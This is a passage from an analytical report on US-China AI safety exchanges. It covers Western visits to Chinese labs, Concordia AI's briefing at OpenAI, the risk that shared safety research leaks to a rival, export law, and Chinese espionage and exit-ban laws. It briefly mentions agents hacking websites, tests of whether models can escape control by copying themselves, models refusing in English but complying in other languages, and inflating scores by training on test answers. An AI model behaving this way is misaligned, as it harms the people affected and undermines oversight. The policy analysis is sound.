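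The accounts also include remarks that a propaganda official would not have chosen. A founder told Wang and the others that his company had to buy Huawei's chips but did not use them. Another said that "the best talents are still running away from China". Lambert ended his warm report by saying that, as an American, he wanted American laboratories to be clear leaders in every part of the field. The visit may still have affected the visitors' judgement, but the published accounts give no clear example of an unexplained change of position.

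Politeness did limit what the visitors asked. Some of the companies may have been using smuggled chips, and Xu writes that the visitors did not press their hosts about it because "we had no interest in being naughty guests". Colville found that formal meetings left little room for sensitive questions, such as how closely the Cyberspace Administration of China supervises the laboratories. Critics say influence begins this way, but these visitors told their readers which subjects they had not pursued, which removes much of the harm.

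After questioning one host for nearly two hours, the visitors told his researchers in return roughly how many GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, OpenAI has for each researcher. Xu says that their jaws "literally dropped". Such a ratio does not help anyone build a model, though it might help a Chinese research manager argue for a larger budget.

### What they could not have learned at home

The tour's most useful discovery for AI safety concerned agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own by browsing the web or running code. A developer training one company's agents told the group that the main challenge was to stop them hacking websites. The team had written its own safety framework and borrowed from METR, an American non-profit that tests how capably AI systems act without human help. The developers had not needed an official exchange to learn about METR. Colville says engineers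 had been working on such problems for months before the regulator issued its opinions on agents, which came out after the trip. He had seen very little discussion of the subject among Chinese safety specialists until an agent program called OpenClaw became popular. Someone reading only Chinese regulations and policy papers would have missed the engineers' work.

Colville also found that Chinese companies were under commercial pressure to release agents quickly and deal with the problems later, although some foreign analysts take China's many AI rules as a sign that safety is ahead of the technology there. When these companies thought about safety, they were not concerned about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. White similarly reports that most major laboratories have safety researchers, but that they work on content moderation, compliance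 and misuse, and that the fear of existential danger common at Anthropic or OpenAI is largely absent.

Other findings rest on very little evidence. In one late-night conversation, somebody told Colville that the Cyberspace Administration was leaving the companies fairly free for the time being. He thinks this could explain why models from Z.ai and Moonshot discuss human rights in China more readily than those from Alibaba and DeepSeek, but he presents it as a hypothesis that needs proper research. However, Z.ai's model kept to the official line on Taiwan in his 2025 test, so the difference may be small or recent.

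The participants disagreed most about why the Chinese researchers said so little about the social risks of AI. When the visitors asked, they got short answers or none, and several people at different companies defined artificial general intelligence as the moment when AI could replace them. Lambert first attributed the researchers' reticence to humility, but on 7 May he corrected his article and wrote that the system in which they grew up had also shaped the habit. Xu thinks that ordinary researchers leave such questions to the government because they have no way to influence the answer. Wang, the only member of the group who had grown up in China, called the modest answers "the wisdom of what not to say" in front of Westerners who might write it down.

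If Wang is right, a safety researcher from abroad could easily mistake caution for indifference. Her reading is hard to test, because someone with no opinion and someone hiding one give the same answer. It is still a good argument for including people with her background in such groups, and for not concluding from a conversation on a factory tour that Chinese engineers don't worry about AI.

The visitors also gave conflicting accounts of how hard Chinese researchers work. Xu describes researchers who worked through a national holiday and probably slept on cots in the corridor. White dropped in on a laboratory over a holiday weekend, found about six engineers at their desks, and concluded that Chinese overwork is a myth, though he admits that an empty office proves little. Under Lambert's article, a reader who claims to work at one of the laboratories wrote that rivalry between Chinese companies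 is real and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor. Nobody has confirmed who wrote the comment, but hosts may hold things back on any organised visit.

### Concordia AI in the United States

Five months later, in October, a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters to brief technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site SFist, summarises Politico's 18 November report on the visit. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington, appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the UN General Assembly. Google DeepMind had joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

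Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, and Kwan Yee Ng, who runs its international work, said the talks covered Chinese AI research, safety concerns and possible international coordination to slow the development of ever more powerful systems. According to Ng, the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

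In this account, the Americans asked for information and Concordia supplied it. Maxwell does not report what Tse and Ng answered, or that either side asked the other to change its plans. The account comes from Concordia, which would rather be seen as an adviser whom Americans consulted than as a lobbyist, so a participant from OpenAI might have placed the emphasis differently.

Tse and Ng could say what they thought Chinese scientists or officials might accept, but had no authority to promise anything. Beijing's public position was discouraging. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on American laboratories to pace the development of the most advanced AI. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* notes that Washington and Beijing both rejected the idea, and that China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra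 Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, thinks China takes the risks seriously but will not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem.

News of the visit came out at an awkward time for the American hosts, when any laboratory that had talked to a group from Beijing could expect questions. Maxwell mentions a new agreement between the United States and nine allies to secure the AI supply chain against China, a proposal to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and an investigation by two Republican lawmakers into companies that use those models.

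### What is known about Concordia

Concordia and the institutions that host its staff describe it as a social enterprise, meaning a business with a public purpose. Neither that term nor the published profiles of its leaders show whether it is registered as a company or a non-profit, which matters because Chinese non-profits face special rules on foreign money. The profiles also do not show who pays for its work or whether any state body has a formal say in it.

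Concordia's working ties are easier to trace. It wrote its framework for severe risks with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Tse signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai beside a former vice foreign minister. Before joining Concordia, Ng worked with Wang Jisi, a prominent scholar of China's relations with America, at a Peking University institute, according to *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile by AIGI, the Oxford institute where she is a research affiliate. Her work at Concordia includes managing its dealings with the United Nations, the international AI summits and Track II dialogues. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) mentions that the group took part in the Paris summit where CnAISDA made its debut, but Concordia is not one of CnAISDA's eight members.

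Its leaders have at least as many ties in the West. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a biography on a Singapore government website, lists him as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. He was previously a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, and an investment banker at J.P. Morgan. He also co-edited a book for Tongji University Press in Shanghai. One would expect such a career of someone who arranges conversations between the two countries, but it would also appeal to an official who wanted a persuasive messenger, so it is weak evidence either way.

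### The suspicion and the answer to it

A critic would start with Concordia's message. In a Time magazine article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse argued that Americans use China's supposed indifference to safety as cover for a reckless race. Beijing wants to be seen as responsible, and would be pleased to have a sympathetic group say that it is inside an American laboratory. Concordia needs the authorities' tolerance to work in Beijing, which gives it a reason to leave things out. A slowdown by the leading American companies would greatly help their Chinese competitors. In *Guided Intelligence*, a study of how China's AI strategy affects information abroad, Colville, Yang and colleagues list "international signaling on AI safety" among the ways China carries out that strategy, along with encouraging companies to expand abroad.

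The main answer, given in Tse's article, is that Americans who assume China ignores safety need evidence about what is happening in Chinese institutions, and somebody has to bring it to them. Foreigners can check this evidence, because they can also examine the models that the group tested with the Shanghai laboratory. Whether the article's title is true depends on what "seriously" means. The April visitors found Chinese engineers working hard to control their agents, but few who worried about losing control of AI altogether. OpenAI's staff could therefore compare Concordia's briefing with reports by Westerners who had visited the same companies.

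An American pause that China did not match would help Chinese companies catch up. A mutual pause would leave the United States ahead, by about seven months according to a rough estimate from the research group Epoch that Wang cites. The country with more computing power might be giving up more, though. The question Ng reports was about a mutual slowdown, which counts against the simplest version of the charge, that Concordia came to persuade Americans to stop alone.

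### How to tell advocacy from influence work

A sincere Chinese advocate and one acting on orders might both say that China cares about safety. Telling them apart requires evidence from situations where they would behave differently.

Instructions and money would be the most direct evidence. The historian who read the Soviet files on Pugwash found twelve pages of orders for a single conference. Comparable evidence about Concordia would be talking points from a ministry, a payment from a united front body, or an official's right to edit its publications. Neither permission to travel nor a report to officials after the trip would prove much, because Chinese authorities can control anyone's travel, and Topchiev wrote such reports while carrying Western ideas to Moscow. Maxwell's article contains no evidence of instructions or payments, but a newspaper account of a visit would be unlikely to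 include any.

Outsiders can more easily check what the group asks of its own country. Someone directed to influence Americans has no reason to demand anything burdensome of Chinese companies, especially in Chinese, where American officials are not the audience. Concordia's testing of leading models, including Chinese ones, suggests that it is an advocate. But it did this work with a state-backed laboratory, so the testing does not show that the group would press for something the government opposed. If Tse argued in a Chinese newspaper for a binding slowdown that applied to DeepSeek and Alibaba, it would be much harder to call him an instrument of the state.

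Timing can also help identify a directed group, which would probably change its position when the Party's line changed and have no new argument to offer. Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal in September 2026, yet Concordia was discussing a coordinated slowdown with Americans the following month, which looks like independence. But this is only one case, and the Americans seem to have been keen on the subject. A government can also tolerate unofficial conversations about ideas it rejects in public, because such conversations don't commit it to anything.

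Omissions are harder to interpret. Concordia AI's English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, is published under its writers' names. At the end of September it discussed whether it is safe for China to give away its best models, a practice that Fu Ying had defended on safety grounds. A reader could search the archive for awkward subjects that are missing. But a group in Beijing can hardly write as freely as Colville about tests for "core socialist values", and silence on that subject would reflect a limit on every organisation in the city. The silence would still matter, because an audience in San Francisco might hear a good deal about biological weapons and nothing about censorship, even if nobody had ordered it.

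Concordia could settle part of the question by publishing its registration, its funders and any rule under which officials see its work in advance. Its critics already publish some of this about themselves. *Guided Intelligence* names its funder at the front, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a government body that counters foreign influence campaigns, and Colville and colleagues take responsibility for the contents. Readers can therefore allow for the funder's interests when they judge the argument, which they cannot yet do for Concordia. The current evidence supports calling Concordia an advocacy group that works with state institutions, but not a united front body.

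### The charge about data centres

In June 2026 OpenAI said China was likely behind an online operation to sway American opinion on AI, according to *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026). The operation focused on federal technology policy and the data centres that AI needs. Nickel and colleagues expected the finding to encourage Republicans and AI supporters who already claimed that foreigners were meddling in the debate over data centres.

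OpenAI can see misuse of its products that outsiders cannot, but it also needs data centres, so it gains if the public associates opposition to them with Beijing. Its use of "likely" leaves room for doubt about who ran the operation. A finding about covert operatives would not show that any American activist group or media outlet opposing data centres was working for China, since people have their own reasons to object to such buildings, including their size and electricity use.

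OpenAI's accusation, as Nickel and colleagues describe it, concerns online persuasion about infrastructure and has no bearing on safety exchanges. A critic could connect the two because blocking data centres and agreeing to a slowdown would both hold back American AI. But OpenAI's staff, unlike the public reading covert operatives' posts, knew that Tse and Ng came from Beijing and could ask them whatever they liked. The visit took place four months after OpenAI accused China of a covert campaign.

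## Sharing safety knowledge without helping a rival

Critics who worry about what Concordia AI's staff told OpenAI could also worry about what the staff learned from OpenAI. Any serious talk about safety passes knowledge in both directions, and the American companies have more to lose because they are ahead. The US government faced a similar problem in the early 1960s, when it had a safety device that it wanted the Soviet Union to have too.

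### The locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) stops a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the correct code, which protects against a rogue officer or a thief. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, treats PALs as a precedent for AI. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have threatened Americans too.

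*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidents, and the early locks were so simple that the Americans could explain the basic designs without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons or helping the Soviets build more powerful ones.

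The United States did not get as far with China or Pakistan, although RAND thinks circumstances tended to favour sharing with them too. RAND attributes this to the lack of earlier contact. American and Soviet specialists had dealt with one another before they discussed the locks, but the Americans had no comparable history with the Chinese or the Pakistanis. American officials also feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, and so increase the danger overall.

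RAND concludes that Americans should get to know Chinese AI specialists now so that the two countries can cooperate later if they need to. These early meetings need not be ambitious, and restating what both sides already agree on may be enough. RAND also advises Americans to avoid technical matters for now and discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting.

Three cases are weak evidence for a rule about earlier contact. The fear about Pakistan's readiness might have stopped the transfer even after decades of friendly meetings, so the history shows that contact helps but not that it is enough. RAND's advice also has a drawback that the commentary does not discuss. Meetings that only restate agreement leak almost nothing, but critics of legitimation like them least, because the Chinese government gets a photograph and the visitors learn little.

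### Why a safety method can help the other side

Few AI safety techniques are as self-contained as the early permissive action links on nuclear weapons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model more useful as well as more obedient, and it works the same way whoever supplies the feedback. RAND points out that a developer can use it to teach a model American values or the Chinese Communist Party's ideology.

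A developer needs realistic tasks to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and another developer can use the same tasks to train a model to attack. Research into models' inner workings can also lead to more efficient designs, which help Chinese companies more than most because American export controls have left them short of chips.

RAND adds a worry similar to the one about Pakistan. If Chinese AI became easier to control, China's armed forces and the operators of its critical systems would be more willing to rely on it. That would make China a stronger competitor, and its armed forces might use a slightly safer but still unreliable system that starts a crisis. This argument holds only if unreliability is what now keeps the Chinese armed forces from using AI, and RAND gives no evidence that it is. They might deploy the unreliable version anyway, in which case a safer one would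 be better for everybody.

Some areas of safety research look less useful to a rival. Guest and Williams suggest work on how AI systems interact, since several simple trading programs, each working as designed, can crash a market together, as happened in 2010. They also suggest work on detecting when a model behaves abnormally and on making a model avoid acquiring money and influence. A model that avoids acquiring them may be worse at ambitious tasks, so a rival has little to gain by copying the technique for other purposes. Even in these areas, the details may reveal something about the systems the researchers work on.

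Filters that block harmful requests are harder to judge. They don't make a model more capable, but Guest and Williams warn that the United States and China disagree about what counts as misuse. A Chinese company could use a better filter to block requests for help with a pathogen, but also to block questions about Taiwan, because the regulator requires companies to uphold "core socialist values". An American who shares the method to prevent terrorism may also improve Chinese censorship.

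The obvious objection to this caution is that China has excellent researchers who will discover most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts that secrecy may only delay this, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That argument is more plausible in 2026 than when RAND published the commentary, because Anthropic and OpenAI now say their models do a growing share of their research.

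### Four risks in four kinds of joint work

Bucknall and colleagues try to judge particular kinds of work rather than rely on general suspicion. They separate four risks. Joint research might make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, or it might help a rival catch up with the leader. It might expose secrets from other fields, for example if researchers needed to know how a power grid works to estimate what an AI cyberattack would do to it. And it might give a hostile partner a chance to commit sabotage, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

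They then rate these risks for four areas where governments or experts have begun or proposed cooperation. Verification means technical ways to confirm a claim about an AI system. Protocols are written procedures and standards, infrastructure is shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
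|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification scores well because it starts from an existing claim. An evaluator might try to find out what data a developer used to train a model, whereas a verifier is given the model and a particular dataset and checks the claim that the developer used that dataset. The parties can agree in advance what to reveal, as countries did under the Open Skies Treaty, which let them fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

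The risks are greater when people or hardware are involved. An inspector who enters a data centre to count its chips may also notice its security systems. A partner that helps build the checking system could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. This would help, but it would also give both governments a reason to look for flaws and keep them secret.

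Protocols score lowest on every risk because they mostly record common knowledge. For the same reason, they are more political than the other areas. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of international telecommunications standards that Chinese participants had largely promoted. Under a world trade agreement, countries are supposed to use international standards instead of their own, which gives Chinese authorities cover to impose these standards on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues call such misuse the exception. Still, a state can most easily promote its own interests in the area with the least danger of leakage, so an organiser who worries only about secrets will tend to choose the subjects where influence matters most.

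Shared infrastructure ranges from harmless to very sensitive. Britain's and Singapore's institutes have published software for running tests, and sharing it with a rival does them almost no harm. A shared computing cluster for research is riskier because a partner could use it to build something harmful. But the other partners would have some chance of noticing, unlike if that partner did the same work at home.

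Evaluation methods are hard to share safely because a good test has to find out the most a model can do, and the techniques for doing that can also improve the model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers now build the instruction into some products. If an American tester explained a similar trick at a meeting, the other side could use it to improve its models right away. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk than tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, which draw on specialist knowledge that governments protect.

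No rating in the table is worse than "moderate", but this partly reflects which areas the researchers chose. They did not rate the training methods or the research into models' inner workings that worry RAND. The ratings are also judgements rather than measurements, and some of the researchers have a stake in the result. Saad Siddiqui and Conor McGurk work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings, and Yoshua Bengio helped to convene those meetings. But the researchers give a reason for every rating, which makes the ratings easier to challenge than a general assurance that it is safe to discuss AI safety.

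### Subjects on which the two countries already agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards and company papers, and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Their findings are therefore better evidence of real concern than a signature on the Bletchley Declaration.

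Agreement was strongest on ordinary matters. Both countries want AI to be reliable, users to have information about the systems they deal with, and a range of experts to be consulted. Both want to use AI to improve safety, for example by detecting cyberattacks. Agreement on dangerous capabilities was only moderate. The Chinese think tank CAICT tested models for content about hazardous chemicals, which it put in the same category of illegal content as gambling and pornography. The American government asked how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet.

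Siddiqui and colleagues propose different subjects for different meetings:

- The two governments could discuss how to test models for capabilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and criminals.
- Standards bodies could work on reliability and on resistance to attack, but only for commercial products.
- An industry coalition that develops labels for AI-generated content could admit Chinese companies or talk to them separately.
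- Unofficial meetings of lawyers could compare rules for registering models, and scientists at meetings like IDAIS could discuss how to use AI to test other AI.

Their proposal for the governments falls in the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier, though Siddiqui worked on both papers. The two positions can be reconciled, since governments are better placed than professors to decide which of their own secrets to share. Bessent also expects the official dialogue to cover model testing, so officials on both sides will have to decide how much detail to include in a "best practice".

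Much of the American half of the comparison is out of date. Of the 189 American passages that Siddiqui and colleagues coded, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. China's work has also changed. By July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had published a framework that covered biological and chemical weapons, so the two countries' testers probably have more in common now than they did in 2024.

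### One test, shared in four steps

The amount of detail shared matters as much as the subject. Suppose an American group has a test of whether a model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, and discusses the test with a Chinese laboratory at an unofficial meeting. The group could share as little as a warning or as much as the test questions.

The Americans might begin by naming the risk. The public already knows that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, and senior scientists from both countries have signed statements saying so. Repeating the warning reveals no method, though it may persuade a Chinese scientist to raise the matter at home. It can leak information only through emphasis. Guest and Williams note that if participants dwell on one danger, the others may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that someone has seen it in an unreleased model. They might conclude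 the same if they hear that a developer has just begun to test for it.

The Americans might then explain how the test works. One group of volunteers plans the work with the model's help, another group uses only the internet, and experts compare the results. This outline is already published, and it would help the Chinese laboratory find out whether its own model is dangerous, which would benefit Americans too. The explanation becomes sensitive when it covers how to get the best performance out of the model, for example by special prompting or extra training. The Chinese laboratory could use those techniques to make its models better at chemistry or anything else.

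Guest and Williams add a less obvious risk. A government might not want a rival to know how good the rival's own AI is at offensive tasks, because the rival will find it harder to plan around a weapon it cannot measure. Guest and Williams therefore prefer sharing tests of whether a model can escape human control, for instance by copying itself to another server. It is hard to see how China could use a model's ability to escape its owners against the United States. But such tests also measure how well a model acts on its own, so they may help anyone who wants to build a better agent.

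The Americans could also share their test results. How much a rival learns from them depends on which model was tested. If the model is public, the Chinese laboratory can run its own test and learns little from the American one. A result from an unreleased model shows how far the developer has got, which its competitors may not know. Even a remark about good testing practice can reveal this, if the practice only makes sense for a model above a certain level of ability. A result could also show that the unreleased model refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in another language, and an attacker could use that weakness until the developer fixed it.

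Revealing a capability may sometimes be useful. Governments have deliberately disclosed military strengths to calm a rival that feared something worse. But Guest and Williams report that formal models give conflicting results on whether more information makes a technology race safer, so a participant who reveals a score to build trust is taking a risk with his government's secrets.

Finally, the Americans might hand over the test questions and answers, which would transfer by far the most knowledge. A good question tests a step where beginners usually fail, so the complete set shows what specialists consider the hardest parts of making a pathogen, and the answers explain how to get past them. A laboratory could train a model on this material and give it the ability the test was meant to detect. It could also train a model on the answers to harmless-looking questions and then publish a score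 that means little because the model has already seen the test.

The two groups could still cooperate without the Americans handing anything over. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private. In principle, the Chinese laboratory could submit its model to one and receive a score without seeing the questions, and the Americans would never see the model. Both sides would have to trust whoever ran the computer, and the research on verification would be useful here.

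The risks of these four steps would vary by subject. Test questions that check whether a chatbot gives biased answers on hiring could be published in full without harm, but sharing a result from an unreleased cyberattack model might do more damage than sharing the method used to get it.

### What American law allows

American export controls cover advanced chips and the machines that make them, as well as software and unpublished technical knowledge. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu AI to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled items without a licence. It added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that March. The department cited China's military modernisation, and both organisations said the decisions had no factual basis.

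Both had been involved in the March 2024 IDAIS meeting, and the listing does not forbid Americans from meeting either of them. The export rules mostly exempt published information, as well as basic research that scientists intend to publish, so an American professor can discuss a published paper with the academy's staff. Sending them unpublished testing software could require a licence, which the department would probably refuse.

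These rules depend mainly on who receives information and whether it is already public, while the analysts consider what the recipient could do with it. The two can conflict, since a published set of dangerous questions may be legal to share, while a harmless private test of a model's reliability may need a licence. Bucknall and colleagues describe the usual advice to academics, which is to check partners against sanctions lists, look for military links and consult the government's list of controlled items. They complain that few of these checks take account of how a particular technology works.

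Standards are a partial exception. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese organisations on technical standards. Of the kinds of joint work, American policy has therefore come closest to permitting the one that Bucknall and colleagues rate as least likely to leak information. The administration probably did this for commercial reasons, since American companies that stay out of a standards body leave the decisions to their competitors.

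Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. Days after DeepSeek's R1 model caused alarm in Washington, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban Americans from AI research and development with Chinese institutions. The bill would probably make it illegal to test a model jointly, though it might still allow a discussion of red lines. It went to committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027. In 2025, the House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill would also have banned federal research funding for scientists who work with certain Chinese institutions. Negotiators left the ban out of the version that became law that December, but its supporters can try again in later years.

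Even a bill that fails can discourage exchanges. A university lawyer who reads that Congress may punish joint research could advise a professor to decline a legal invitation. This effect is hard to measure because professors who decline rarely say why publicly.

### What passes to China without any dialogue

An exchange adds to a large existing flow of knowledge. Learning from human feedback, the usual example of dual-use safety research, reached China through the open scientific literature. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential paper on it in 2017, six years before the first IDAIS meeting. The research on models' inner workings that led to more efficient designs was also published, so Chinese scientists could obtain both without attending an exchange.

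Many researchers also work together directly. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been American researchers' most frequent partner on AI safety papers since 2017, when it overtook Britain, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Co-authors share drafts, code and failed experiments for months, while participants in a dialogue have a few days and a crowded programme.

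Hiring transfers even more knowledge, because engineers bring their new employers years of experience of what works and what does not. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998 under Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded 01.AI. In 2015 a team there invented a way to train much deeper neural networks that developers everywhere adopted. The laboratory strengthened Chinese industry, but Americans also benefited from its discoveries. The Chinese founder who complained to visitors in 2026 that the best people were still leaving was describing a loss that helps his foreign competitors.

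Developers who release open-source models give away the finished product. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, described a chatbot for military use that they had built from Meta's Llama model. They did not need to meet anybody at Meta. Americans can study Chinese open-source models just as closely.

A company can also learn from a closed model by distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it used may have contained some. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its Claude models. Outsiders cannot easily check these accusations because the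 accusers, who compete with the accused, hold the records. If even part of them is true, the Chinese companies learned far more from millions of answers than they could have from conversations at a safety exchange.

The comparison strongly supports Guest and colleagues' view that people overrate the danger of leakage, at least for methods. It is less reassuring about accidental disclosures in conversation, because papers and open models contain only what their makers chose to release. A researcher might let slip that an experiment failed and save a competitor months of work.

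Americans can also learn from these meetings. RAND notes that, at the time of its commentary, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American experts were still debating how to design such a system. China's experience could help the two governments decide what their new alert channel should cover. Chinese regulators could explain which reports proved useful and which companies avoided filing them, without either country revealing how it trains a model.

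## The danger to Chinese participants

A Chinese regulator who told Americans which companies had avoided filing incident reports might help both countries, but he would also be giving a rival government unpublished information about a strategic industry. Whether this was a crime would depend on who had approved the conversation and how the security services interpreted several broadly worded laws. Most Chinese participants in AI safety meetings are professors, company researchers or staff of small groups. They know less than a regulator does, but the same laws apply to them.

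### What the laws cover

China's legislature revised the Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, and the new version took effect that July. Article 4, in China Daily's English text (*Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023), covers acts such as joining a spy service or accepting a task from one. It also covers stealing, buying or "illegally" providing state secrets, intelligence, or any other document, data or material related to national security. Faegre Drinker (2023), an American law firm, points out that in the 2014 law this provision covered only state secrets and intelligence, and that the revised law does not define the added category, so the authorities can decide what falls under it.

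Test results showing that a Chinese model can find weaknesses in software plausibly relate to national security, and so might a remark about how many chips a laboratory has. The word "illegally" gives a speaker some protection, but other rules determine what is legal. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government office, warned that any document could count under this wording and that academics and researchers might face legal risks. The office's job is to give such warnings, and this one mainly concerned foreigners, but its reading matches the law firm's.

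The clause on accepting tasks does not mention whether the person knew who was asking. A Chinese scholar who writes a short paper at an American participant's request may not be able to tell whether that American also reports to an intelligence agency, much as the guests of the China Reform Forum could not tell who their hosts were. A court might require proof that the scholar knew, but an investigation can do harm even without a trial. According to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, officers investigating espionage may inspect a person's belongings and electronic devices, obtain documents and summon people. One inquiry could expose the correspondence of everyone who had attended the same meeting.

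The State Secrets Law, whose latest revision took effect in May 2024, matters most to people with official ties. Its list of secrets includes "secret matters" in science and technology, which is nearly circular. The revision also added "work secrets", a looser category for matters that are not state secrets but could have adverse effects if disclosed. People with access to state secrets need permission to go abroad, and restrictions continue for a period after they leave the post. A professor who has read a ministry's draft rules on AI is the person foreigners most want at an unofficial meeting, because she knows what the government is considering, but she is also the most likely to break this law by answering their questions.

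China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations, in force since January 2017, restricts who may organise and pay for a meeting. A foreign non-profit must either register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under police oversight. The law bans such organisations from "political activities" without defining the term. Chinese people who knowingly cooperate with an unregistered group can face up to ten days' detention. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes come under separate rules, so a workshop that Berkeley runs with Tsinghua is legally easier to hold than the same workshop run by an American advocacy group. The IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Shanghai had Chinese co-hosts, which a foreign non-profit would probably have needed anyway.

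China's State Council announced the newest rules, which cover travel, on 31 July 2026, and they took effect on 15 September. Its stated aims were to standardise border administration and protect travellers' lawful rights. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), ministries may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving, with no time limit, if the person has broken rules on exporting technology in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Citizens whose illegal acts abroad harm national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. The authorities must normally explain a ban in writing, unless an explanation could affect national security, so a researcher might learn of a ban only at the airport.

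Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read the regulation as fairly restrained. They write that a ban on technology grounds requires a violation and that nobody may lose the right to travel solely because of their job or employer. But they also advise companies to consider whether "oral communications" abroad could count as a transfer of controlled technology, and they tell key technical staff to check in advance and keep records. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, is less reassured. In an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), he says that security offences can be "vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will understand the rules only after seeing cases. Both may be right, since the lawyers are interpreting the text, while Chong is concerned with who decides whether its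 requirements have been met.

Employers can keep people at home more simply, by refusing permission to travel. State universities decide whether staff may travel on official business, and they need permission to host international conferences. Some state bodies hold their employees' travel documents. Song and Guan distinguish these workplace procedures from an exit ban, which only a competent authority can impose and border officers enforce. An employer can refuse a trip without accusing the employee of anything, and the refusal leaves little evidence for an outsider to find.

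Suppose a researcher at a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai wants to present tests of AI-enabled cyberattacks at a workshop in Singapore. Her employer must agree to the trip. The foreign organiser's invitation letter must be accurate, because the new regulation makes the issuer responsible for its contents. She has to judge whether her slides, or her answers to questions, would describe controlled technology. If an American she talks to over lunch later turns out to work for an intelligence agency, she may have to explain that conversation too. She would probably have no trouble, but a more cautious colleague might decide not to go.

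### Travel advice, passports and exit bans

The laws and regulations are public, but almost everything known about their use against people in AI comes from journalists' unnamed sources. The first report came in March 2025, when the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists the reported reasons as fear of data leaks, technology theft and poaching. Also in March 2025, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

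The best-documented case is that of Manus, a company that makes AI agents. It began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced in January that it would examine the deal. Manus became independent again in August after Beijing refused to let Meta keep it (Stanciuc 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*).

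The treatment of the company's founders is less certain. The *Financial Times* reported, citing three sources, that the state planning commission summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing in March 2026, questioned them about investment rules and told them not to leave the country, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. Nobody had charged them with anything at that point. Manus had been an admired example to other Chinese founders, but public praise evidently had not protected Xiao and Ji.

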